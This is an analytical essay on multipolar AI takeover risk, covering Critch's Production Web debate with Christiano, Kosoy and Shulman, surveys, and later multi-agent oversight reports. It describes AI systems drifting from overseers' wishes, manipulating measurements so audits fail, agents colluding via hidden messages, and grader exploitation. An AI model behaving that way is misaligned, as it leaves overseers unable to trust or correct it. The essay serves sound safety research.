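In the selection model, the objection is serious but not decisive. The automated share can grow even if most companies never automate, as long as some do and customers move to them. Shimi's obstacles would mainly reduce *g*. If automated companies grow only five percentage points a year faster than the rest, they need about 92 years, rather than nine, to go from 1% of production to half, which gives legislators and voters far more time to respond. If customer backlash or the cost of mistakes makes *g*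 negative, the automated share shrinks.

A useful test would be whether companies with little human management gain market share from similar companies that keep more of it, and whether they can do so without staff who step in when something goes wrong. The number of companies using AI would be weaker evidence, because a firm that pays for a chatbot may leave every important decision to its managers, and a firm may also adopt software that loses it money.

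Large companies that face little competition could slow the process down, which complicates Gilbert's interest in antitrust policy. A monopoly can keep its human managers even if software would be cheaper, because its customers have nowhere else to go. Breaking it up might increase the competitive pressure that Critch wanted to reduce. Competition law could also prevent companies from agreeing to automate more slowly. But the legal test in the Production Web covers only harm to consumers, so new grounds for antitrust action might let governments intervene while goods were still cheap. Whether antitrust enforcement would help therefore depends on what it targets.

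Even perfect efficiency would not be enough to cause human extinction. As Christiano had told Carlier and Davidson, people can grow richer while their share of wealth shrinks. For people to die out, the automated companies must also take or ruin something they need, such as farmland, and people must be unable to stop them by law or force. Critch's stories include both steps, but competition to produce more explains the first better than the second.

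Another reader replied to Shimi's review that the post was well written and showed that some important problems do not depend on agency. But this reader thought most of the danger comes from agents, and that the post was therefore a distraction. Kosoy and Christiano had expressed a similar view in 2021, when they asked what would go wrong in the Production Web if each company's AI really were trying to do what its owners wanted.

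## Would aligning each system be enough? The dispute of 2021

Critch published his stories on 31 March 2021, and a long argument developed in the comments about whether ordinary misalignment was enough to explain the disasters in them. One story, the Production Web, describes automated companies that trade among themselves until humans die out. Vanessa Kosoy began the argument by saying that the companies' management software failed to serve its owners' goals. If so, the danger would be removed by solving single/single alignment, the problem of getting one system to do what one person or organisation wants.

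Kosoy could think of other reasons why a world of many systems might need extra research. Systems that each serve their own user well might still ruin something that all the users share. An aligned system might have to compete with misaligned ones already in use, so making it safe could not make it less capable. And a system with several users would have to balance their goals. But she found none of these reasons in Critch's stories. Critch replied that he was only asking for more attention to existing fields such as fairness, transparency and computational social choice, not for a new kind of research.

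### The argument step by step

Christiano agreed with Kosoy and pressed Critch on how the story was supposed to work. The main line of their exchange goes like this:

1. If the AI that runs a company is aligned with the shareholders, it uses the company's resources for their benefit.
2. In the Production Web, the companies prosper while farmland, water and oxygen run out, and the shareholders die along with everyone else.
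3. Kosoy and Christiano conclude that the companies' AI was not aligned with the shareholders.
4. Critch answers that the boards cause the problem. At first, each automated chief executive has regular "alignment check-ins" with its board. These slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them, even if it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely.
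5. Every board would like all the others to keep their check-ins, but the boards fail to reach an agreement. Critch therefore sees the disaster as a failure of bargaining between companies.
6. Christiano replies that a system which drifts away from what its board wants once nobody is checking is misaligned. An aligned one would work just as fast and still hand over the shareholders' money when they asked for it.

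Christiano's reply depends on a distinction between how a company grows and what it does with the proceeds. Suppose two automated construction companies both reinvest nearly everything they earn, but only one would buy farmland for its shareholders if food ran short. Until then they behave identically, so competition gives neither an advantage. Christiano accepted that competition would push companies to produce and save as much as they could. He asked why an aligned company could not do the same and still respond to its shareholders.

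He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to its board what was going wrong. Critch answered that the board would already have told it to move too fast for such conversations. This answer is not very convincing, because the system in Critch's account can warn the board that dropping check-ins has drawbacks. It could presumably also send a message when the oxygen is running out, which would hardly slow the company down.

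*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* also gave Christiano some direct support by describing the companies' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters. Christiano took this as plainly stating that the companies were misaligned. Critch said he would have called them "imperfectly aligned", but was happy to use "misaligned".

Another commenter questioned whether companies aim to benefit their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where a shareholder lives, or by destroying a competitor in which the same person holds shares. An AI system that faithfully maximised the share price would harm the shareholder in both cases. That is a fair point about companies, but it doesn't separate Critch's position from Christiano's, because Christiano's 2019 story already included systems that pursue profit as a proxy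 for what people want.

### Alignment as yes-or-no and as a degree

Critch thought part of the disagreement was about the word "aligned". He took Christiano to mean a yes-or-no property, while he himself meant a degree of alignment, or the process of increasing it. He argued that research would make systems better aligned without making any of them perfectly aligned, and that it is dangerous to treat a number close to 1 as if it were exactly 1. His example was that 1 to the millionth power is 1, but 0.9999 to the millionth power is almost zero.

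The arithmetic is correct, since 0.9999 to the millionth power is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, but multiplying is only appropriate in certain cases. Suppose AI systems make a million decisions, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an irreversible disaster. If that chance doesn't depend on how earlier decisions turned out, multiplying gives the probability that none of them causes such a disaster.

Other assumptions give very different results. If all the decisions come from copies of one model that either has a fatal flaw or doesn't, they may all succeed or fail together, and the chance of safety could still be 99.99%. If each decision instead gives people 99.99% of the benefit they wanted, the losses don't multiply, and people get 99.99% of the total. The losses would multiply if each system trained its own successor and passed on 99.99% of its concern for people. Half of that concern would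 be lost after about 7,000 generations.

The check-ins matter most when people can correct mistakes. If overseers catch and reverse 9,999 of every 10,000 dangerous decisions, the chance of getting through a million decisions safely is about 99%. Without overseers, the chance for the same systems is practically zero. This is the strongest argument for Critch's view that boards could cause a catastrophe with fairly well-aligned systems by removing oversight under competitive pressure.

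Critch accepted that there might be a "basin of convergence", meaning that a system that starts out sufficiently well aligned would tend to correct its remaining faults. It would then make sense to call such a system simply "aligned". But he doubted that the basin was wide, or that anyone could define it without considering the other people with a stake in the system.

Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and thought even a single scale was too simple. But he objected that the systems in the story would score very badly on any such scale, because they know they could do something much better for their owners and don't care. He called a system that keeps its board happy from one decision to the next, while drifting further from what the board really wants, a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. The million-decision calculation doesn't address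 this objection, because it is about occasional mistakes, while Christiano was describing systems that understand the harm and continue.

One commenter suggested that Christiano and Critch might be imagining different kinds of check-ins. If a small team can correct a system in a couple of days, the system was probably only slightly misaligned. If correcting it takes a large part of the effort spent training it, Christiano's description fits better. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as systems became more capable, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a competitive company.

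### Could aligned systems do the bargaining?

If the underlying problem is that boards can't agree, their AI systems might reach an agreement for them. A commenter asked why automated chief executives would not each notice the danger, suggest a way to coordinate and start negotiating with the others. Well-aligned systems could then develop the bargaining methods that Critch wanted researchers to work on in advance.

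Kosoy had made a more formal version of this objection. She took Critch to be arguing that making a system more aligned reduces its capability, so systems that can't cooperate will give up alignment to stay in business. She replied that systems that can cooperate would instead agree to stay aligned. The agreement would benefit all of them, so companies would have a commercial reason to use cooperative AI, and regulators would only have to deal with the few that irrationally refused.

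Kosoy thought this argument had merit, but objected that once people have one aligned system, they can ask it to design a cooperative one. She added that an uncooperative system would have a reason to make itself cooperative if it assigned even a small probability to others doing the same. She found it plausible that solving single/single alignment would also solve cooperation, though she wanted more research on the question.

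Another commenter gave an example of how two nearly aligned systems could still end up in a destructive race. Each system gives 90% of its weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources, and training leads both to play Nash equilibria. If the only equilibrium is an all-out contest for resources, they might make the Earth uninhabitable.

Some invented payoffs show how this could happen. Suppose a system that races alone takes 50 units of control from the other, and each system that races destroys 5 units of human value. Racing alone then raises a system's score by 0.5 (0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 5) and lowers the other's by 9.5. If both race, neither gains control, human value falls by 10, and each system's score falls by 9. Racing is therefore better for each system whatever the other does, but both would be much better off if neither raced.

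Two systems in that position have a lot to gain from an agreement. The commenter who suggested the example doubted that powerful systems would fail to reach one, because systems that are bad at bargaining would probably also be bad at acquiring resources. The commenter also thought an AI that chose its plans by predicting what people would approve of would not follow a strategy that killed them. Christiano agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically a good bargainer. Delegating negotiations to AI would therefore work only if systems learned to bargain before competition did irreversible damage, and if they could verify and enforce their agreements.

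### What human values would cost

Critch also worried that organisations with no aim except acquiring more resources tended to outcompete those that also valued other things, such as people having good relationships with their children. Christiano agreed that the purely resource-seeking ones would gain ground, but thought they would do so extremely slowly.

He gave the example of an economy where the average savings rate is 99% and one person saves only 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he said, that person's share of it will have fallen by about half. He didn't say whether these rates were percentages of wealth or of income, which affects the result.

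Suppose first that the rates apply to all wealth, and that wealth doubles in each period before anyone spends. The economy then grows by a factor of 2 × 0.99, or 1.98, per period, and takes about 13.5 periods to grow 10,000-fold. The 95% saver's wealth grows by a factor of 1.90 per period, so their share falls by about 43%, to (1.90/1.98)^13.5 ≈ 57% of what it was.

If the rates apply only to income and growth is continuous, the saver's wealth grows at about 96% (0.95/0.99) of the economy's rate, and their share falls by about 31%. Christiano's estimate of "about half" is therefore a little high under these assumptions, but his conclusion still holds.

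It survives less well if people save a percentage of all their wealth and growth is slow:

| What people save from | Fall in the 95% saver's share | Growth in the saver's own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Income only, with continuous growth | 31% | About 6,900-fold |
| All wealth, which doubles each period before spending | 43% | About 5,700-fold |
| All wealth, which grows 10% each period before spending | 99% | About 120-fold |

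In the slow case, the economy needs about 108 periods to grow 10,000-fold, so the saver pays the extra 4% of wealth many more times. The saver still gets much richer, but loses nearly all of their relative influence. Christiano's argument is strongest when AI makes the economy grow very fast, as it does in the Production Web.

Keeping people alive might not cost a fixed percentage of wealth. Suppose people start with 100 units and must spend 10 each period on food, clean air and safety, while a competitor that starts with the same amount spends nothing. If wealth doubles each period, people have 190 units after the first period and 370 after the second, while the competitor has 200 and then 400. People never fall behind by as much as 10%. This is roughly why Christiano thought a group that cared about people could give everyone a rapidly rising standard of living with a small fraction of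 its starting wealth.

The result changes if people own less at the start. With 12 units and the same needs, they end up with about a sixth as much as a competitor that also started with 12. With fewer than 10, they eventually run out. Critch accepted that supporting humans costs very little in the long run, but he thought that ignoring them could give a real advantage early in a takeoff with many powerful actors. These figures support him if people enter that period owning little, or if their needs become more expensive as industry takes over land and pollutes the air. Christiano had considered whether a habitable environment could become very expensive relative to the economy, and found no version of this plausible.

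He also pointed out that taxes usually move far more from high savers to low savers than in his example. He was unsure what happened to taxes in Critch's story, but guessed that Critch imagined low-tax countries outcompeting others. He thought this would happen even more slowly, and that seizures of property in war would matter much more. If competition did cause harm, he expected it to come from such wars or a race to claim resources in space, and he wanted to discuss treaties that could prevent them.

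### Subcultures that value only power

When pressed on where the early advantage would come from, Critch described two cultures, A and B, that both have very powerful AI and want to preserve human values. A subculture within A comes to care more about efficient business than about people. The change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and agree to stop it. The subculture makes A more productive, and A begins to threaten B. By then, A's leaders can no longer control the subculture, and B lets a similar one develop to keep up. People who don't care whether humanity survives gradually gain power, and eventually they lose control too.

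The AI in this version is aligned with its users, but the users have dangerous values, so single/single alignment would not prevent the disaster. But Christiano asked why the subculture would outcompete B, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest their money to have more influence later.

Critch answered that the easiest way for B to gain influence would often be to invest in the subculture's companies or copy their methods. As companies of this kind spread, they would coordinate easily because they would all value the same thing. He connected this to Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with uniform values might beat groups with mixed ones.

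Christiano wanted a concrete example. Suppose the United States and China both have companies that make widgets. Critch seemed to be claiming that the two widget industries would cooperate better than the two countries would. But an American company that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose business to one that sold them, and selling them would also be better for the United States. Christiano couldn't see why competition would favour companies that cooperated across borders for the sake of production.

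Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. That doesn't fully answer the question, because companies that cared about people could make the same deal. He argued more convincingly that bargaining may succeed for simple goals, such as production, and fail for complicated ones, such as protecting human values. A mine and a steelworks can quickly agree on a price per tonne. An agreement to keep a river clean needs a way to measure the damage and must cover every factory on the river. Production could therefore increase faster than protection even if the companies didn't value production for its own sake. This would explain part of Critch's story, though not why well-informed, aligned systems would keep making such deals once people's lives were at risk.

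### Would governments stop the race?

Carl Shulman's argument was about who has the power to stop such a process. By his figures, the United States produced over $20 trillion a year in 2021, or over $40 trillion together with its NATO allies and Japan, and China produced over $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. The AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. These powers already regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they had avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons.

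Shulman assumed that single/single alignment worked well enough to keep a government's own AI from blatantly lying about a coming extermination. Superintelligent advisers would then warn the leaders of the great powers that unregulated AI was going to kill everyone, including them. Within each country, aligned AI could help the government suppress any company or product that tried to overthrow it. Between countries, only a few governments would need to agree, and each was powerful enough to sacrifice a lot for safety and still be ahead of smaller competitors.

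Shulman compared this to avoiding nuclear war rather than to fighting climate change, since leaders would be trying to prevent their own imminent deaths. The comparison fits once the danger is obvious, but the early part of the Production Web looks more like climate change, with large benefits now and disputed harm later. Shulman's argument therefore depends on advisers who can settle the dispute in time. As an exception, he said leading powers might fail if AI let tiny companies or countries match them, in AI or in weapons of mass destruction, before those powers could prevent it.

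*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* raised the same question again in 2024. Its author worried that many people controlling their own obedient superintelligences might still bring about a catastrophe, and found none of the commenters' proposed solutions workable. But after the discussion, the author thought that humanity could survive with a handful of such systems under a few governments. This view agrees with Shulman's that small numbers matter, but leaves open how those governments would keep the number small.

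Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that American and Chinese cultures would not race to give up control of their AI. Critch himself saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would progressively reduce their control over their technology and its safety until humanity went extinct against its will this century. He put the chance of a unipolar world takeover at about 3% at most. Both estimates had fallen considerably over the previous three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments had put more pressure on the technology industry.

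Critch chose these numbers by judgement and did not derive them from a model. They also don't clearly separate his view from Shulman's, because Critch's 10% could include races in which the AI systems were badly misaligned, and Shulman agreed that a robot rebellion might well involve software from several companies or countries. Shulman thought competition was the main reason people would give inadequately aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. But he denied that companies could race to extinction without an extreme failure of single/single alignment, and he thought reasonably effective alignment would eliminate most of the risk.

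Another commenter replied with a version of Critch's flash war, in which two countries' automated defences start a war that kills everyone. The leaders let AI systems make most military decisions because they mistakenly believe the systems are excellent at it. The systems are trying to help. They commit themselves to instant retaliation, tell their leaders about it and honestly persuade them that this is the safest strategy, so the leaders don't realise they are taking an enormous risk. A crisis then triggers the commitments, and the war moves too fast for anyone to stop.

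Shulman found it implausible that leaders would delegate completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. He expected AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction to forecast the danger reasonably well. Bargaining might still fail and lead to mutual destruction, but on average the outcome should not surprise the leaders.

The commenter was less sure. Leaders might see AI systems outperform people in many areas and wrongly assume they would also do so in a military crisis. Competition might discourage careful testing, and governments had trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Even if leaders could take back control during a war, they might believe their systems were better at fighting it. If leaders did judge their systems correctly, that might be because earlier research on AI cooperation had produced good simulations and ways to inspect how one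 system reasons about another.

The flash-war example shows that Shulman's argument requires advisers who are competent as well as honest, and leaders who know how competent their advisers are, whereas intent alignment covers only honesty. Shulman acknowledged that even with aligned advisers, the United States and China might also wreck the world by knowingly taking huge risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. But he doubted that technical work on multi-agent learning would help much. He thought that aligned systems could do that work once they were smart enough, and that the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between the people developing AI.

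### Christiano's alternative story

On 7 April 2021, a week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. "Outer" alignment is the problem of training a system on the right objective. In the story, AI takes over more and more of manufacturing, investment and defence. People can no longer judge the systems' plans, so they train the systems on how good the results look afterwards.

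People in this world know that their systems are flawed. When a system produces results that only look good, they respond with better sensors, audits and regulations, and each correction works for a while. But the systems are still learning to make the measurements look good. Eventually they are capable enough to control what people see, and the measurements no longer reflect much of what is happening.

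Like the Production Web, this story involves many automated companies, a booming economy and competition that makes it hard to slow down, and in both, people notice serious problems too late. Critch's companies escape supervision because they operate too fast for people to keep up. In Christiano's story, people expand their supervision, but it fails because it depends on measurements that AI can manipulate.

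One commenter thought this difference mattered in practice. If Critch is right, people might be able to live with imperfectly aligned systems indefinitely, as long as they reduced competition and maintained strong institutions to monitor the systems. The commenter called this "AI Safety via Constant Vigilance" and saw Christiano's story as a counterexample, because people in it try vigilance and it eventually fails. The story shows how that could happen, but not how likely it is. Still, it identifies a problem that better cooperation alone would not fix. A treaty requiring every company to keep its check-ins is of limited use if the people checking can no longer tell a good result from a faked one.

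Rohin Shah discussed both stories in his newsletter and found them plausible. He noted that Critch presented the disaster mainly as a failure of coordination and Christiano as a failure of intent alignment. Shah thought both failures made the stories much more plausible, and that largely eliminating either one would make them implausible.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance that alignment is inadequate and, if it is, a 50% chance that people fail to coordinate around the problem. The chance of catastrophe is then 20%, and halving either number reduces it to 10%. On this view, the choice between the two kinds of work depends on which number researchers can reduce more easily. Shah still guessed that technical researchers would usually achieve more on intent alignment, though he and Critch agreed that a person's interest in the subject mattered more.

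### Concessions and remaining disagreements

Critch conceded that he should have described the Production Web more clearly as a bargaining failure. He also said that the web could be misaligned with human culture even if each part served the people who dealt with it well enough for them to let it continue. When Christiano wondered whether he saw cooperation itself as the problem, Critch said no, the problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment, and solving it would require being good at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano said they broadly agreed on this.

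They still disagreed about what new researchers should work on. Critch expected huge technology companies to keep trying to make their systems do what the companies wanted, so he thought a new researcher would contribute more by studying how companies and countries could bargain with and govern one another. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment at the time, that a field can't expand overnight, and that fast progress in AI might leave no time to catch up later. He also expected many customers to be satisfied with misaligned systems that seemed to be doing a good job, so he thought commercial incentives might not produce enough safety.

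That last point is a problem for Critch. The boards in his own scenario are content with systems that will eventually help to kill them, which suggests that companies can try hard to make AI do what they want and still stop too early. Critch argued that companies deploy AI once it is reliable enough to give them a competitive advantage, and that this standard is too low to keep humanity safe. If so, alignment research that raised the standard, or made it easier to exceed, would be valuable too. Critch agreed that better alignment would be good if the deployment date stayed the same. He and Christiano could not agree on how much sooner alignment research would lead companies to deploy, and Critch noted that much of the relevant information about companies' plans was confidential.

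Christiano supported work on coordination in general, but thought that studying existing institutions and their problems would usually be more useful than multi-agent learning or computational social choice. Critch thought Christiano was underestimating what technical ideas could do for human institutions. He gave the example of blockchain technology, which lets people make agreements that software carries out automatically. He argued that a technical insight had changed how people could cooperate, though he didn't claim that blockchain would save the world.

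Critch objected that almost everyone concerned about extinction worked on alignment and almost nobody worked on cooperation, but he stressed that he was not asking Christiano or other established alignment researchers to change fields. Near the end of the discussion, he planned a new post to clear up the main confusions. He had still not given Christiano an example of a deal that companies devoted to production would make with each other but companies loyal to their shareholders could not.

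## The questions the critics named and what became of them

In 2021, Critch complained that too few people worked on cooperation, which is different from saying that researchers could picture only one kind of disaster. An August 2020 survey of researchers suggests that they could picture several.

### What researchers believed in 2020

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent the survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They approached independent researchers and people at the field's main organisations, including CHAI and Mila.

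Earlier surveys had asked AI experts how likely a catastrophe was. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that in one survey from 2012 to 2014, people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance at around 20%, and those in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) instead asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to judge what kind it was likely to have been.

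Respondents had six options. In the one labelled "Superintelligence", a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. Two others were the two parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The remaining three were a war between people that would not have been catastrophic without AI, deliberate misuse of AI, and anything else.

The median answers for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the means were between 15% and 18%. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, 20%. So on average, respondents thought the catastrophe was much more likely to be something other than a sudden takeover by one system. About 69% had lowered their estimate for the takeover scenario since their first year in the field, though some may have come to expect a different disaster first.

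The respondents disagreed a great deal. Every option had at least one supporter who gave it 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Depending on the scenario, answers were on average 9 to 18 percentage points from the mean. That distance would have been about 28 points if respondents had split evenly into six groups, each certain of a different option. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers. The median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die).

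The results are rough. The options overlapped, and at least one respondent was unsure whether to count a disaster that a well-designed AI would have prevented, such as a nuclear war in a world that had never built such an AI. The survey also came before Critch's stories and had no option for failed bargaining between AI systems, so anyone who feared that had to choose "other". Most of the other scenarios respondents described had no public write-up.

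The survey's best evidence that the alternatives were neglected is that researchers considered the five named scenarios about equally likely, although "Superintelligence" had received far more scrutiny than the rest. Almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years, and most of the writing about them was in blog posts.

### Many systems, but still misaligned ones

In September 2021, Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven stories of AI takeover. They defined a takeover as any future in which AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions. They classified the stories by whether AI improves in a sudden jump, whether one system or many take over, and how the systems' goals go wrong. Goals can go wrong because trainers chose a bad objective, or because the system learned a goal unrelated to that objective.

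| Story | Speed | Systems in control | How the goals go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's single superintelligence | Fast | One | Either way |
| Critch's fast Production Web | Fast | Many | Bad objective |
| Christiano's 2019 post, Part I | Slow | Many | Bad objective |
| Christiano's April 2021 story | Slow | Many | Bad objective |
| Critch's slow Production Web | Slow | Many | Bad objective |
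| Christiano's 2019 post, Part II | Slow | Many | Unrelated goal |
| Kokotajlo's soft takeoff with one winner | Slow | One | Either way |

Five of the seven stories Clarke and Martin discuss involve many AI systems, so by 2021 the stories people told no longer usually had a single winner. But the systems are misaligned in all seven, and Clarke and Martin set aside how the systems would cooperate or fight with one another.

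Clarke and Martin also ranked most of the slow stories by how badly the systems' objectives fit what people want. In Part I of Christiano's 2019 post, the systems have to satisfy such a rich set of measurements that mass killing would be hard to hide, and Clarke and Martin thought there might be an even chance that some people would survive. In Christiano's April 2021 story, the measurements are easier to fake. The fit is worse in the Production Web than in either of these, because its companies train their systems to maximise output and do not reward them for human approval. This reading favours Kosoy and Christiano, who had said that the Production Web story was about misalignment, over Critch, who had presented it as a failure to bargain.

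Researchers had therefore considered a world of many AI systems, but Critch's complaint about technical work still holds. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he worried that the people who thought technically about AI and extinction barely overlapped with those who thought technically about processes that do not depend on any particular agent. The second group was large and growing, and included researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning who studied how alliances, shared languages and tragedies of the commons emerge among AI systems.

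### The critiques side by side

The critics' objections varied. The table compares them on the three assumptions of the single-agent picture: that one system dominates, that one person instructs one machine, and that disaster comes from an agent with a plan.

| Text | Assumption rejected | Main cause of failure | Role of alignment | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 2019 | One dominant system; an agent with a plan | Misuse, disruption, or somebody building a dangerous agent | Easier if each service has a limited task | Keep tasks limited and leave choices to people |
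| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | An agent with a plan | Incentives that push people towards danger | Technology that works as intended can still lead to disaster | Norms, regulation and wider expertise |
| Christiano, 2019 | One dominant system | Proxies that stop tracking what people want; systems that seek influence | Solving it would prevent most of the danger | Research on intent alignment |
| Clifton, 2020 | One dominant system | Threats and failed bargains | Aligned systems may still fight for their owners | Research on commitment and transparency |
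| Critch and Krueger, 2020 | One person instructing one machine | Many people deploying many systems without coordination | Necessary, but may hasten deployment | Technical research on every class of delegation |
| Dafoe and colleagues, 2020 | One person instructing one machine | Missed chances for mutual gain | A separate problem | Research on the abilities cooperation needs |
| Critch, 2021 | All three | Competition that continues whoever takes part | Helpful but insufficient | Less competitive pressure and better bargaining |

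Of these critics, only Christiano thought better alignment would remove most of the danger. This explains why he could agree with Critch about what a disaster might look like but disagree about what researchers should do. Together, the critics raised six questions that the single-agent picture does little to answer.

### How would society notice that its measures had failed?

Christiano raised this question in both of his stories. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he says it is not inherently bad if only AI systems understand some things, since most people already don't understand most things. The difficulty is knowing when trusting those systems has become a mistake.

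Random audits work well when the auditor can recognise cheating. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of a company's invoices are fake and an auditor can recognise any fake on sight. Checking 50 invoices gives a 64% chance of finding at least one fake, and checking 200 gives a 98% chance. If an AI system makes the fakes so well that the auditor recognises only one in a hundred, checking 200 invoices gives a 4% chance. The auditor would need to check nearly 20,000 to get back to 98%, and if the fakes were perfect, no number would be enough.

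Researchers have since shown in experiments that models can learn to exploit a weak grader during training. Whether something similar could happen across a whole society has received less attention. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, proposed measuring how much influence people and AI systems each have over the economy, culture and politics. These measurements would be an independent check on figures such as growth or reported satisfaction, which could keep improving while people lost control. But people would probably need AI's help to collect them, which could make the check less independent.

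Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) address a smaller version of the question in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report on organisations that deploy AI agents, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. They warn that agents may coordinate through hidden messages, that the agents' communication may drift into forms people can't read, and that human overseers may soon be unable to keep up with the amount of activity. They also note that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that later ones may lack. For example, an overseer learns little from reading agents' messages to each other once the agents stop using plain language.

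### How could society recover if many systems failed together?

Christiano and Hubinger had both described how many systems might fail together, but neither explained what recovery would require.

Recovery is a separate problem from prevention. Suppose a country has enough engineers to repair two water utilities a day. If one utility fails, its customers have water again by the next day. If 50 fail together, the last customers wait 25 days. Making the systems ten times more reliable makes this disaster rarer but does not shorten the wait. The country needs more engineers, stored water, or staff who can still run the pumps by hand to shorten it.

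Critch suggested that such dependence might grow because engineers often fix a problem with one tight connection by adding another. He thought this made the building of tightly coupled systems, which the sociologist Perrow had warned about, a robust agent-agnostic process in itself. He agreed with the computer scientist Tom Dietterich that AI developers should learn from organisations that run hazardous operations with very few accidents.

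Small failures might help people prepare, but Clarke and Martin pointed out that such failures could also make preparation harder. If AI advisers mislead politicians or an automated surveillance system breaks down, people may trust their institutions less and find it harder to agree on a response. In a later hypothesis about AI risk, which takes this further, smaller disruptions could gradually weaken economic and political institutions until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

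The most systematic later treatment is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a February 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and many co-authors for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Its causes of risk include the spread of failures through networks and the unstable dynamics that can follow. These help explain how a collapse might start, but the report has much less on how a country would keep its hospitals running afterwards, so recovery remains the least developed of the six questions.

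### How can several parties oversee one system?

ARCHES classifies cases where several parties share one AI system as multi/single, and Critch and Krueger found that earlier research agendas had mostly left these cases out.

One part of the problem is who should be able to switch the system off. Suppose three countries share a system. Each has a 5% chance a year of ordering a shutdown by mistake, and an 80% chance of recognising a real danger if there is one. If their judgements are independent, the rules compare like this:

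| Who must agree to a shutdown | Chance of a mistaken shutdown in a year | Chance of stopping a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Any one country | 14% | 99% |
| Two of the three | 0.7% | 90% |
| All three | 0.01% | 51% |

Requiring two votes out of three seems a sensible compromise only if the countries judge independently. If all three get their warnings from the same AI adviser, they may all miss the same danger, and the second and third votes add little. A country that benefits from the system may also vote to keep it running even when it knows it shouldn't.

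Other researchers have worked on how a group should instruct a system. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. In 2024, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, argued that social choice theory should guide how developers combine conflicting human feedback. Critch had ranked this field near the top of his list in 2020. But a developer can consult the public and still ignore it, and the participants in Anthropic's exercise had a say in the instructions without gaining any control over the system.

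Reid and colleagues use the term "federated governance" for organisations that share rules rather than a single system, such as companies whose agents trade in a marketplace with agreed rules. Each company gives up full control over what happens there, and conflicting incentives can cause new failures. Reid and colleagues do not examine cases in which the people behind an agent break the agreed rules. For rival countries, this is the hardest part of the problem, because they have to plan for cheating.

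### What emerges when acceptable systems interact?

In his Future of Life Institute interview, Critch said that existential risk was most likely to come through externalities, costs that fall on people outside a transaction. His March 2021 post quoted an example by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In it, Bob uses an AI system whose values differ from ours to build a great business, and the system gets the future in return. The bargain suits both of them and is bad for everybody else. Grace argued that it is wrong to look for a single culprit, because the outcome needs both a short-sighted Bob and a misaligned AI.

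Testing each system separately will not find problems of this kind, and testing them together is a lot of work. Fifty systems form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. If a failure appears only when three particular systems interact, a laboratory that tests 100 random groups of three has about a 0.5% chance of including that group. Researchers therefore need a theory of which combinations are likely to be dangerous.

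Hammond and his co-authors began to classify the ways groups of AI agents can fail. They divided failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal get in each other's way), conflict (their goals differ), and collusion (they cooperate against the wishes of the people they should serve). They also described seven factors that make these failures more likely, including unequal information, selection pressure, agents' inability to make binding commitments, and abilities or goals that appear only in a group. Manheim had described some of the same problems in 2019, but the newer report covers more of them and connects them to experiments with language models.

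Reid and colleagues organise the problem by who can act. The easiest case is singular governance, where one organisation controls every agent and can test or stop the whole group. Federated governance is harder, and in open environments agents interact with unknown parties on the public internet and nobody is in charge. Singular governance resembles the single/multi class in ARCHES, and the other two cases divide the multi/multi class by whether the parties share any rules. This addition is useful because a company that discovers a problem can fix it under singular governance but may only be able to withdraw its own agents in an open environment.

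Singular governance is no guarantee of safety, however. One developer was responsible for all the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

### How could people keep their influence once nobody needs their work?

*Gradual Disempowerment* is the most direct attempt to explain why people who lost their jobs would also lose political power, which ARCHES had left unclear. Krueger co-wrote both papers.

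The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles, institutions can neglect people and still function. People still have formal means of control, such as voting, but governments and companies can work around them more easily. Losses in one area then contribute to losses in others. For example, wealthy automated companies can pay for lobbying and media, and the resulting laws and opinions can make them wealthier.

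Tax revenue illustrates how people could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose a government raises 100 units a year, 80 of them from taxes on wages. If half of all workers go on strike for a year, it loses 40% of its income and will probably negotiate. Now suppose automation raises its revenue to 300 units, with only 15 from wages. The same strike would cost it 2.5% of its income. This government can afford to triple every pension, but its citizens have much less power to make it do so.

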